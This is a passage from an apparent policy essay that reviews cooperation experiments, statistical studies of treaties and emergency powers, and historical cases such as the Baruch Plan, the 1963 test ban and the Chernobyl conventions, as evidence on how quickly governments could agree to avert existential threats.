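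In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players each paid roughly 20 euros over the whole game, so the rich had to catch up. The amount rich players paid in the first free round was a good predictor of the result. It averaged 3.17 euros in successful groups and 2.06 euros in failing ones. Poor players did not make up for rich players who held back. Afterwards, 90 percent of poor players agreed that the rich should have paid more during the free rounds, but only 62 percent of rich players did.

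An early and visible payment by the wealthiest states might therefore do more to secure an emergency agreement than weeks of argument about fair shares. The experiment cannot fully establish this because the researchers did not assign rich players to be generous, and the generous ones may have been in groups that would have cooperated more anyway.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved results mainly by helping cooperative people keep going when their group had fallen behind, but committed free riders ignored them. Such messages are enough where others can cover a shortfall, but they would not secure a laboratory ban that needs the most reluctant government's consent.

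Players are also less willing to pay for benefits that arrive late. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) used the six-player game with an extra 45 euros per person at stake. Players received any unspent money immediately. If their group raised less than 120 euros, they had a 90 percent chance of losing the extra 45. Some groups would get the 45 euros the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, whose benefits would come over decades and go mostly to other people.

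*People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), a press release from the Max Planck Society, reports that seven of ten groups succeeded when the money came the next day, four of ten succeeded when it came after seven weeks, and none of the eleven groups offered oak trees succeeded. Average contributions in the three conditions were 108, 83 and 57 euros, respectively.

The striking oak-tree result combines two changes, because the reward came later and also went to someone else. The seven-week condition changes only the delay, and with ten groups in each condition, the fall from seven to four could easily be chance. A government asked to give up a profitable technology for the sake of people in the next century would face both a delayed reward and one that goes to others. Stopping a pathogen that could escape next month would benefit its own citizens almost at once.

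### Handing over the power to punish

In all these games, players can respond to a free rider only by withholding their own money. An enforcer gives them another option, and binding votes can partly substitute for one. *Cooperating with the future*, by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, tested such votes in a game where people decide how much of a shared resource to leave for those who play after them. When players voted on how much to take, they consistently preserved the resource. The vote allowed the cooperative majority to restrain the greedy, and it reassured people who would cooperate only if others did. It worked only when it bound everyone, because a holdout that can ignore the result is not restrained, and the others lose their reassurance.

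*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) studied a more direct transfer of power. Groups of five played 20 rounds together. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and could contribute any amount of it to a project that paid each member 0.3 units for every unit contributed. Each unit contributed earned the group 1.5 units but returned only 0.3 to the contributor, so a selfish player would give nothing. If all five gave everything, each would earn 30 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

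Players could then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and took 1 unit from the target, which is a weak deterrent. In some groups, players could give part or all of their punishing power to another player before each round. A player who received all of one other player's power could take away 2 units for each unit spent, and the player who gave it up could no longer punish anyone.

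Contributions declined in groups where everyone kept equal power to punish, but rose slightly in groups where players could transfer that power. Players tended to give it to people who contributed generously and had already punished free riders. These enforcers used the power, and they earned less than the group average because punishing cost them money. Other players began to contribute more when power became concentrated, before the enforcer had punished them.

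Concentration of power alone doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers gave each group in a third set the same pattern of power as a group that had chosen its own, but its members had no say in who received the power. Contributions declined much as they did under equal power. In a different experiment, *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* likewise found that imposing a single punisher did not increase cooperation, although it stopped players from penalising generous contributors.

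Letting groups choose their enforcer freely does not guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 groups that could transfer power and fell in the other ten. The difference was whether power ended up with someone who reliably punished free riders. The successful and unsuccessful groups were much alike on this measure in the first third of the game and diverged only later. Governments setting up a body in a hurry would have to choose the enforcer before seeing how it behaves.

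States might also leave the punishment of defectors to the strongest state. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that players left it to the member best able to punish, without any discussion and even when that member lost money by punishing. This solution is quick and needs no treaty, but in a real emergency the strongest state may be the one whose laboratory all the others want to close.

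The enforcers in *Building the Leviathan* had little opportunity for abuse because they could not keep the money they took from others, sell their protection or stop members from taking their power back in the next round. In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) let a leader with the power to punish accept bribes. Contributions to the common good fell by 25 percent. Giving the leader more power reduced contributions further, whereas it usually increases them in experiments with an honest enforcer. People who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more willing to accept bribes.

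Obvious remedies for corruption, such as transparency, helped in some conditions but reduced contributions further when leaders were weak and the common project offered poor returns. Exposing a corrupt enforcer doesn't help much if nobody can replace it with a better one.

Central enforcement looks appealing in these experiments because people who choose a willing enforcer often do better than people who try to police one another. The experiments also suggest that an emergency agreement should first settle who selects the enforcer, what it can gain from its position, and how members can take their power back. If there is time to negotiate only one of these, the last may be the most valuable. Players in the successful groups could correct a bad choice after a single round, but governments that have granted open-ended powers may never be able to.

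### From students to governments

Most players in these experiments were university students or staff, playing with money the researchers had given them. They decided alone, in one sitting, without having to persuade a parliament or win an election. Anonymity probably made cheating easier for them than it is for a government that will need its neighbours' cooperation again. On the other hand, everyone knew the rules, had the same information and had good reason to believe what the researchers told them about the risk.

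That last difference matters most for existential threats, because laboratory games largely remove the doubt that leads sceptical governments to free-ride. Players who are told that the risk is 90 percent hear from no rival experts and no industry claiming it is 5 percent. A group's success under those conditions is weak evidence that governments would believe a disputed forecast. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to climate policy, which is much more complex than reaching a known target.

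The differences between conditions are more informative than the success rates, which don't show that world leaders would avert a well-understood catastrophe eight times out of ten. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the same kind of people, under the same rules, keep their promises when they know the threshold and break them when they don't. The theory predicted this, and two research teams in different countries have found that an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation.

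Crisis exercises restore some of what laboratory games leave out, because participants represent a particular country or agency, argue face to face and respond to a scenario. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* describes one such exercise, World Climate. Its participants form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, the other developed nations and the other developing nations. Each delegation receives a briefing memo for its nation or bloc but is free to make any decision. A facilitator plays a senior United Nations official and explains the consequences of carrying on as usual.

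The delegations then negotiate how their fossil-fuel emissions will change up to 2100, how much they will do to protect or plant forests, and how much money they will pay into a UN climate fund or ask from it. These negotiations are closer to real diplomacy than buying poker chips, because a delegation can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. But the exercise groups dozens of governments into two blocs, which removes much of the difficulty of getting them to agree among themselves.

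World Climate is meant to motivate people to act, as the study's title indicates. Its designers choose the scenario, the opening presentation and the available options for that purpose. Participants who reach an ambitious agreement have shown that they understood the lesson, but they don't have to carry out the agreement by, for example, closing coal mines. If they fail to reach one, the facilitator can use the failure to teach them something, and they face no real consequences.

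Exercises for officials on pandemics, asteroids or AI are weak evidence for a reform that their organisers already wanted to recommend. A scenario in which governments fail for lack of a central authority cannot be independent evidence that they need one, because the organisers decided what would go wrong. Running the same scenario many times, with the authority present in half the runs, would be a fairer test, but senior officials rarely have time for it.

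A single exercise can still be useful for finding practical faults. If two ministries each believe that the other has the power to close a laboratory, an exercise can expose the confusion in an afternoon, and they can settle who has the power before an emergency. The officials taking part usually cannot decide whether their governments would then agree to close it.

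## Statistical studies of treaties and of states of emergency

Laboratory games mostly leave out the pressure that parliaments, industries and voters put on governments during negotiations. Researchers have timed hundreds of real negotiations, counted how many countries joined the resulting treaties and tried to measure what the treaties achieved. Others have studied what happens inside countries whose leaders cite exceptional necessity to claim *emergency powers*, meaning authority beyond the normal rules. None of the governments in these studies faced an existential threat.

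### How long governments take to agree

Most of the data concern trade agreements, which are numerous and fairly easy to date. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news reports on 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found an average of 28 months between the announcement of talks and the announcement of a deal. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, a working paper on 198 trade negotiations since 1990, found an average of 30 months and a median of 21. A few very long negotiations raise the average. Australia and South Korea took almost fourteen years, while India and Sri Lanka signed after 26 days.

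Governments can therefore conclude a real treaty in under a month, but that record belongs to two neighbours. Moser and Rose estimated how the size of the group affects the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal. In their model, the rate is proportional to

n^(−0.642)

where n is the number of countries. Doubling the number of countries cuts the rate by about 36 percent. Going from two countries to twenty cuts it by 77 percent, and it halves again if the countries come from more than one region of the world. In any given month, talks among twenty countries from several regions are roughly one-ninth as likely to finish as talks between two countries from the same region.

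The worldwide rounds of trade talks held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also became longer as more countries took part.

| Round | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay, 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva, 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon, 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |

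Group size can't explain the whole trend. The Dillon Round had only three more participants than the first Geneva round but took almost four times as long, while Torquay had more participants than either and finished in seven months. The subject of the negotiations probably mattered too. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so there were easy cuts to make, and the first round reduced 45,000 tariffs in half a year. An emergency coalition could move just as quickly if the steps needed to avert the threat happened to be easy.

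Fearon's model predicts that states will settle sooner when delay costs them more. Moser and Rose's data allow a rough test, because countries that already sell a lot to one another should have more at stake in a trade deal. These countries did not finish negotiating noticeably faster, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

Mölders (2016), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, studied 107 trade agreements from the start of talks until they came into force. Deeper agreements, meaning those with more commitments beyond the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. Two-country deals were faster on average, but the Pan-Arab Free Trade Area took just under a year and a deal between Panama and Chile took more than ten.

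Mölders also found that less democratic governments tended to negotiate more slowly, although legal and political checks on leaders lengthened the talks too. In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, democracies were faster only when the agreement was modest. Their advantage disappeared once an agreement required countries to go beyond their earlier treaties on at least 19 percent of the tracked provisions, as about 35 percent of the agreements did. Lechner and Wüthrich attribute this to elected leaders hesitating over commitments whose effects voters cannot foresee. An emergency treaty would almost certainly contain such commitments, though frightened voters might punish leaders for hesitating.

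Talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to their subject. In 2010 China postponed trade negotiations with Norway after the Nobel Peace Prize went to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Rival powers trying to agree on how to handle a shared danger would have to set aside many such quarrels.

### What shortens the process

Escape clauses let members suspend their obligations in stated circumstances, such as a sudden flood of cheap imports. Lechner and Wüthrich scored agreements from 0 to 5 on how many of these clauses they offered, and each extra point was associated with talks about 11 percent shorter. Each point on a similar scale for restrictions on using the clauses was associated with talks about 19 percent longer. Escape clauses are little help where a single exemption could be fatal, as with a ban on making extinction-level pathogens.

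An end date may be a safer concession. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares agreements on several subjects from a random sample. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for some other reason. This fits Fearon's prediction that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. However, governments may prefer end dates for minor or experimental agreements that would have been quick to negotiate anyway, so adding one to a difficult treaty might save much less than half the time.

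A *sunset clause* ends an agreement or a power on a set date unless members renew it. It could therefore make an emergency treaty quicker to sign and less dangerous once in force.

The length of negotiations also seems to depend on who makes the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined negotiations over 168 agreements. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. Governments may trust an organisation's experts on postal rules or disease reporting but want to control anything that affects their defences. Or organisations may step in on security mainly when talks between states have already stalled. If the pattern is causal, having a United Nations agency write the first proposal would tend to speed up talks on a pandemic agreement but slow down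 talks on limiting weapons.

Treaties often take effect years after governments agree on the text. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists the dates for 29 treaties on intellectual property and 21 mainly on other subjects. The median wait was 3.56 years for the intellectual property treaties and 1.86 years for the others, even though the intellectual property treaties typically needed only five countries to join before they took effect, compared with twenty for the others. Lowering the number of ratifications required may therefore save less time than diplomats hope if governments feel no urgency about ratifying. The list is small and mixed, so the medians are only a rough guide.

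All these figures probably understate how long cooperation takes. Studies of completed agreements leave out talks that collapsed, and both the United States and Canada have abandoned a large share of the trade negotiations they began. The figures also count only the time after governments agree to talk. In an emergency, governments could use up much of the notice time arguing about whether to meet.

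The data are less informative about how fast governments could move if they had to, because the samples include no case in which ministers believed that delay might kill everyone. That belief would give them a stronger reason to cut corners than the exports lost in another month of trade talks.

### Whether ambitious treaties attract fewer members

Gilligan proved that breadth and depth need not conflict when each country can accept a different limit. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested for this conflict in 211 global environmental treaties. They counted the countries that had ratified each treaty by 2006 and compared treaties with and without particular features, adjusting for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

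| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| Rules for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Specific targets made countries less likely to ratify, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Assistance could more than offset this effect. Multiplying the estimated effects suggests that a treaty with both targets and assistance for all members would attract about 25 percent more ratifications than one with neither.

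The enormous figure for developing countries calls for caution, because governments are most likely to offer this assistance in treaties that need the whole world to take part, and they also try hardest to recruit members for those treaties. The model's predictions for individual treaties can also be far off. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had 109, and 56 for a convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

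Bernauer and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too encouraging. Many of the enforcement provisions may have been too weak for countries to fear. Negotiators may also have weakened the treaties beforehand to attract members, and the hardest problems may never have led to a treaty. The study is therefore better evidence of which finished treaties countries will accept than of which treaties they can be persuaded to write.

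Counting ratifications also gives every country the same weight. By that measure, Kyoto did far better than the model predicted, even though the United States, one of the largest emitters, never ratified it.

Whether a group has cooperated before may matter as much as its size. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov, 2021) analysed 234 trade agreements and found that larger groups made shallower first agreements. This trade-off between size and depth was absent from follow-up agreements, which Chacha and Nussipov attributed to what members had learned from the first. It was also absent when an established regional bloc negotiated with an outsider, because the bloc had already narrowed its internal differences and the talks resembled a bargain between two countries.

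A treaty that governments draft from scratch after a warning would be a first agreement, and first agreements are the least likely to be both broad and deep. States that expect to need a strong agreement in ten years could sign a weak one now. The evidence that an earlier agreement helps is only suggestive, because groups that disliked their first agreement probably didn't return for a second, and those that did return may have found it easier to cooperate from the start.

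An organisation can also become shallower after its founding. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to GATT or the WTO, and treated this extra trade as a measure of depth. It used a *gravity model*, which predicts trade from features such as the size of two economies and the distance between them. Each organisation increased trade most when it had the fewest members. The effect weakened as countries joined and eventually became too small to distinguish from zero.

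Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Members could block rules against newer barriers to trade, so governments that had promised to lower tariffs could protect their industries in other ways. Under GATT, even a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO removed that veto, but any member could still block the appointment of judges. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments that the WTO's appeals body had only one of the three judges it needed to hear a case.

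Many other things changed as membership grew over these decades, so the effect of that growth is hard to isolate. Early members also started with high tariffs that were easy to cut, while later cuts could raise trade less. But the veto problem is plausible in any organisation, and it matters for the design of emergency agreements. An agreement that needs every country to join does not have to let every member block inspections.

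### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that treaties on trade and finance generally worked, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features negotiators control, only enforcement seemed able to make those other treaties more effective.

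This is the strongest statistical argument for putting enforcement into an emergency agreement. The likely drawbacks look tolerable, because Bernauer and colleagues found no sign that enforcement provisions kept countries from joining, and Lechner and Wüthrich found that stronger rules for settling disputes made no clear difference to the length of trade talks. However, provisions weak enough not to deter any country may also be too weak to change behaviour, and no study here measures both effects for the same set of treaties.

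The success of trade treaties may not carry over either, because countries can answer a broken trade promise with their own tariffs but have no equivalent penalty for a secret laboratory.

It is also hard to detect statistically whether a treaty has made a rare disaster less likely. Suppose a treaty cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic laboratory escape from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Over twenty years, the chance of seeing no escape rises from about 82 percent to about 98 percent. Twenty years without an escape would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty worked, even though it had removed nine-tenths of the danger. Studies that average the effects of ordinary treaties may miss this kind of benefit, which is the kind needed against an existential threat.

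### What emergency powers do to the countries that use them

Governments might need emergency powers to carry out an emergency treaty, for example to close private laboratories without waiting for new legislation. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney compared democracies under a state of emergency with other democracies over several decades and found that democratic institutions were considerably more likely to decline during an emergency.

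Leaders may declare emergencies where democracy is already failing, so the emergencies may not have caused the decline. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies are fragile and 80 are sturdy. A fragile one has a 30 percent chance of decline in a given year and a sturdy one has a 5 percent chance, with or without an emergency. If ten governments from each group declare an emergency, the chance of decline averages 17.5 percent among those twenty countries and about 8 percent among the rest. Decline would be about twice as likely in the countries that declared emergencies, even though the emergencies had no effect.

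Researchers can correct for this if they can measure fragility in advance, but no dataset records a leader's intentions. The event behind the declaration, such as a rebellion or an attempted coup, may also damage democracy by itself. The warning to designers of emergency rules holds under either explanation, though. If leaders who want to weaken democracy tend to seek emergency powers, making those powers easier to obtain helps them, even if the powers would never corrupt anyone else.

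The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt study *emergency constitutions*, the constitutional rules on who can declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers follow. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, they found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

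The same pattern could arise if countries with weak public services are also the ones that write sweeping powers into their constitutions. Emergencies also differ, since an earthquake mostly requires ambulances and sound buildings, while a laboratory threat might require one decisive order. Still, anyone who expects extra authority to improve safety has to explain why it did not do so here.

Studying the COVID-19 pandemic avoids part of the selection problem, because the same danger reached nearly every country within months and no leader chose it. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) recorded violations of democratic standards in governments' responses, including emergency measures with no time limit, abusive policing, discrimination against minorities and restrictions on the media. Countries with worse violations did not have lower death rates.

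Repressive governments can hide deaths more easily, which should have made their methods look more successful than they were, yet no benefit appeared. This weakens the claim that governments had to choose between democratic standards and saving lives. It is not an argument against strong measures in general, because a lawful lockdown with an end date did not count as a violation.

Formally ending an emergency power may not restore the previous limits on government. Early in the pandemic, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that permission within months, but it also passed a law creating a new kind of health emergency that the government could declare more easily.

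### Higgs's ratchet

The American economist Robert Higgs developed a general theory from such cases in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of government growth in the United States. He argued that the federal government expanded sharply during the two world wars and the Depression, and shrank only part of the way back after each one. This tendency of governments to keep the powers they took in a crisis after it ends is called a *ratchet*, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

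In Higgs's account, a frightened public demands action, and leaders prefer methods that hide the cost. Conscripting soldiers or fixing prices looks cheaper than raising taxes to pay market rates. After the crisis, the new agencies have staff and clients who want them to continue, courts have approved powers they once doubted, and citizens have grown used to a larger government. The next crisis therefore begins with many of these changes still in place. For example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks during the Depression by invoking a law that Congress had passed for the First World War.

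That example also shows why spending figures are a poor test of the theory. An unused law costs nothing, but it can give a later leader power that nobody would grant again. Even where spending is the right measure, comparing its level before and after a crisis can mislead. Suppose a government spends 20 percent of national income before a war, 45 percent during it and 25 percent afterwards. If spending would have reached 24 percent anyway, because the population was ageing or voters wanted better schools, the war accounts for only one of the five extra percentage points.

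Governments have grown without these crises too. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. Governments also give up some emergency powers, as the United States did when it ended wartime rationing. Higgs makes a good case that crises can leave governments with lasting authority, but he can't show how often this happens, because he chose one country and its most dramatic episodes.

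No study of national emergencies includes a world authority. A president who clings to emergency powers may face elections, courts, foreign pressure and citizens who leave. A world authority that escaped its members' control would have no foreign rivals, and nobody could move beyond its reach. But today's international bodies depend on their members for money and have no police of their own, so seizing power would be much harder for them than for a president. The national data are a better guide to what might happen inside the countries that carry out an emergency treaty, where existing police would enforce the new rules and existing courts would have to restrain the police.

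## Nuclear and ozone agreements: when rivals agreed quickly and when they did not

Most of the agreements in those datasets concerned trade or ordinary pollution. Governments have occasionally negotiated over dangers that frightened them far more, sometimes with bitter rivals. In 1946 they tried and failed to put atomic energy under international control. They later agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones (1963), to warn one another about reactor accidents (1986), and to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (1987).

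### The Baruch Plan

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. By January 1946 the United Nations had created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The American government asked a small board of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design a workable system. The board drafted a basic plan in about two months, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress.

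President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate for the United States. Baruch altered the plan before presenting it to the commission on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he changed it partly because he refused to be a mere messenger for other people's ideas.

Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Wu notes that diplomats had never before tried to set up worldwide control of a scientific discovery.

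The experts wanted the authority to run dangerous plants itself because they didn't think inspection would be enough. Most of the steps towards peaceful atomic power are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, anyone else's plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The experts also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would have an overwhelming lead.

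Baruch estimated that a government that seized a plant could build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Even the complete system might therefore have given a year's warning or less. He concluded that punishment had to be swift and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, defended the veto when he presented his government's proposals on 19 June.

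The veto dominated the public argument but probably mattered little. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. Downs and colleagues argued that treaties requiring large changes in behavior need strong enforcement, but the only serious penalty available in this case was another world war.

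The order of the steps was much harder to settle. Gromyko wanted states to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out a system of control. Baruch wanted the control system working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources near the beginning, while the United States would keep its weapons until near the end.

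Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, criticised this arrangement at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

American officials had reasons for moving slowly too. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. But moving in stages, as Baruch's plan proposed, could have given the United States an advantage, because it could have stopped after the survey with its bombs and new knowledge of Soviet resources.

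Inspection had a similar difficulty. Any system thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet atomic plants were.

On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The talks continued until November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

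A better plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe find so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Leaders who expect to stay ahead for years have little reason to give up their lead to avoid a race.

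The Soviet Union showed one hint of flexibility in November 1946, when its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested accepting permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway does not take the two men's cables as evidence that either thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

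The plan did not fail for lack of time. The Americans had a detailed proposal within eight months of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test came four years after the bombing. The plan would have been extremely deep, but it failed the breadth test because the Soviet Union, the only other country close to becoming a major atomic power, was one of the two members that did not vote for it.

The episode also shows a danger in proposing joint control, which is that people can use a state's refusal to justify war against it. Several American generals and writers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. No government adopted this idea.

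### The missile crisis and the test ban

Governments began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The talks repeatedly stalled over inspection, because the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory and the Western powers did not want to rely on its word. In September 1961, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* records that the four nuclear powers conducted 178 tests in 1962, more than in any earlier year.

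In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Eight months later, in June 1963, they agreed to set up a hotline for urgent messages between Moscow and Washington. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated that he would accept a test ban that left out underground tests.

American, British and Soviet delegations then met in Moscow on 15 July, agreed on a treaty within ten days and signed it on 5 August. It came into force on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis. ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy, attributes the speed of the talks to almost a decade of earlier deliberation.

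The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests are hard to tell apart from earthquakes at a distance, so banning them would have brought back the dispute over inspectors. Leaving them out avoided that dispute, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, but also let the arms race continue. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the declassified records, sees the treaty as a sign of a deeper failure and argues that it made underground testing routine.

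The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground cost much more.

The treaty's breadth was also limited. France and China refused to sign, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and China carried out its first nuclear test in October 1964. Three countries could stop most of the fallout by themselves, so they didn't have to wait for others. But the treaty would have failed if one more nuclear power had been enough to cause a catastrophe.

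The treaty closely resembled the offer that Moscow had rejected thirteen months before the missile crisis, so the crisis did not produce a better arrangement, though fear may have made Khrushchev willing to accept an old one. He could also have accepted it because both sides had just completed an enormous series of tests and had less to lose from a ban than in September 1961. The sequence of events fits both explanations.

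The 1963 agreements may have prepared the way for larger ones, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the first Soviet-American limits on missiles in 1972. But a partial agreement can also reduce the pressure for a complete one. Once tests moved underground, voters were no longer exposed to their fallout. Diplomats eventually negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests, but forty years after the Moscow talks, the United States and some other major powers had still not ratified it.

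### Chernobyl and two accidents without a treaty

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident, and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusual radiation two days later and Sweden pressed Moscow. It did not disclose the full extent until 25 August. Governments nevertheless had two binding conventions ready to sign by late September, five months after the explosion, which is about a quarter of the time the median trade negotiation takes.

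They could move this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civil nuclear energy, already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. The agency employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and it had already issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping affected countries. No other organisation had this combination. The UN General Assembly lacked the technical knowledge, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union.

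Soviet politics helped too. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had begun to promote greater openness, and the concealment of Chernobyl had embarrassed it.

The two conventions require little of governments. One requires a country to promptly warn others about a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders. The other commits countries to cooperate in arranging emergency help, but lets each decide whether it can provide any. Neither requires governments to make reactors safer, let in inspectors or close plants. Countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

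A duty to warn had some value, since the Soviet Union had just shown that it might stay silent without one. Governments could also accept it easily, because it would require nothing of them until something went wrong. The negotiators had no real deadline, because they were preparing for the next accident and the conventions would have been almost as useful a year later.

Seven years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Foreign governments sent observers, asked for reports and reviewed their own safety rules. They did not negotiate a treaty, because the accident exposed faults in American regulation that the United States could correct alone.

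American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, through which they set standards, inspected plants and compared one another's performance. After Chernobyl, companies around the world used it as the model for an international association. The IAEA also responded to the 1979 accident, starting safety reviews in 1982 for countries that requested them. An accident that produces no treaty can therefore still produce people and methods that become useful after a worse one.

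The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA had another 25 years of experience by then, but its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the damage was in Japan, and governments had already filled the obvious gap in international law in 1986. The remaining measures, such as compulsory safety standards and inspections, were more difficult because they would cost every nuclear country money and limit its independence. If governments deal with the easy parts of a problem after the first shock, they may achieve less after a second shock of the same size.

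### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

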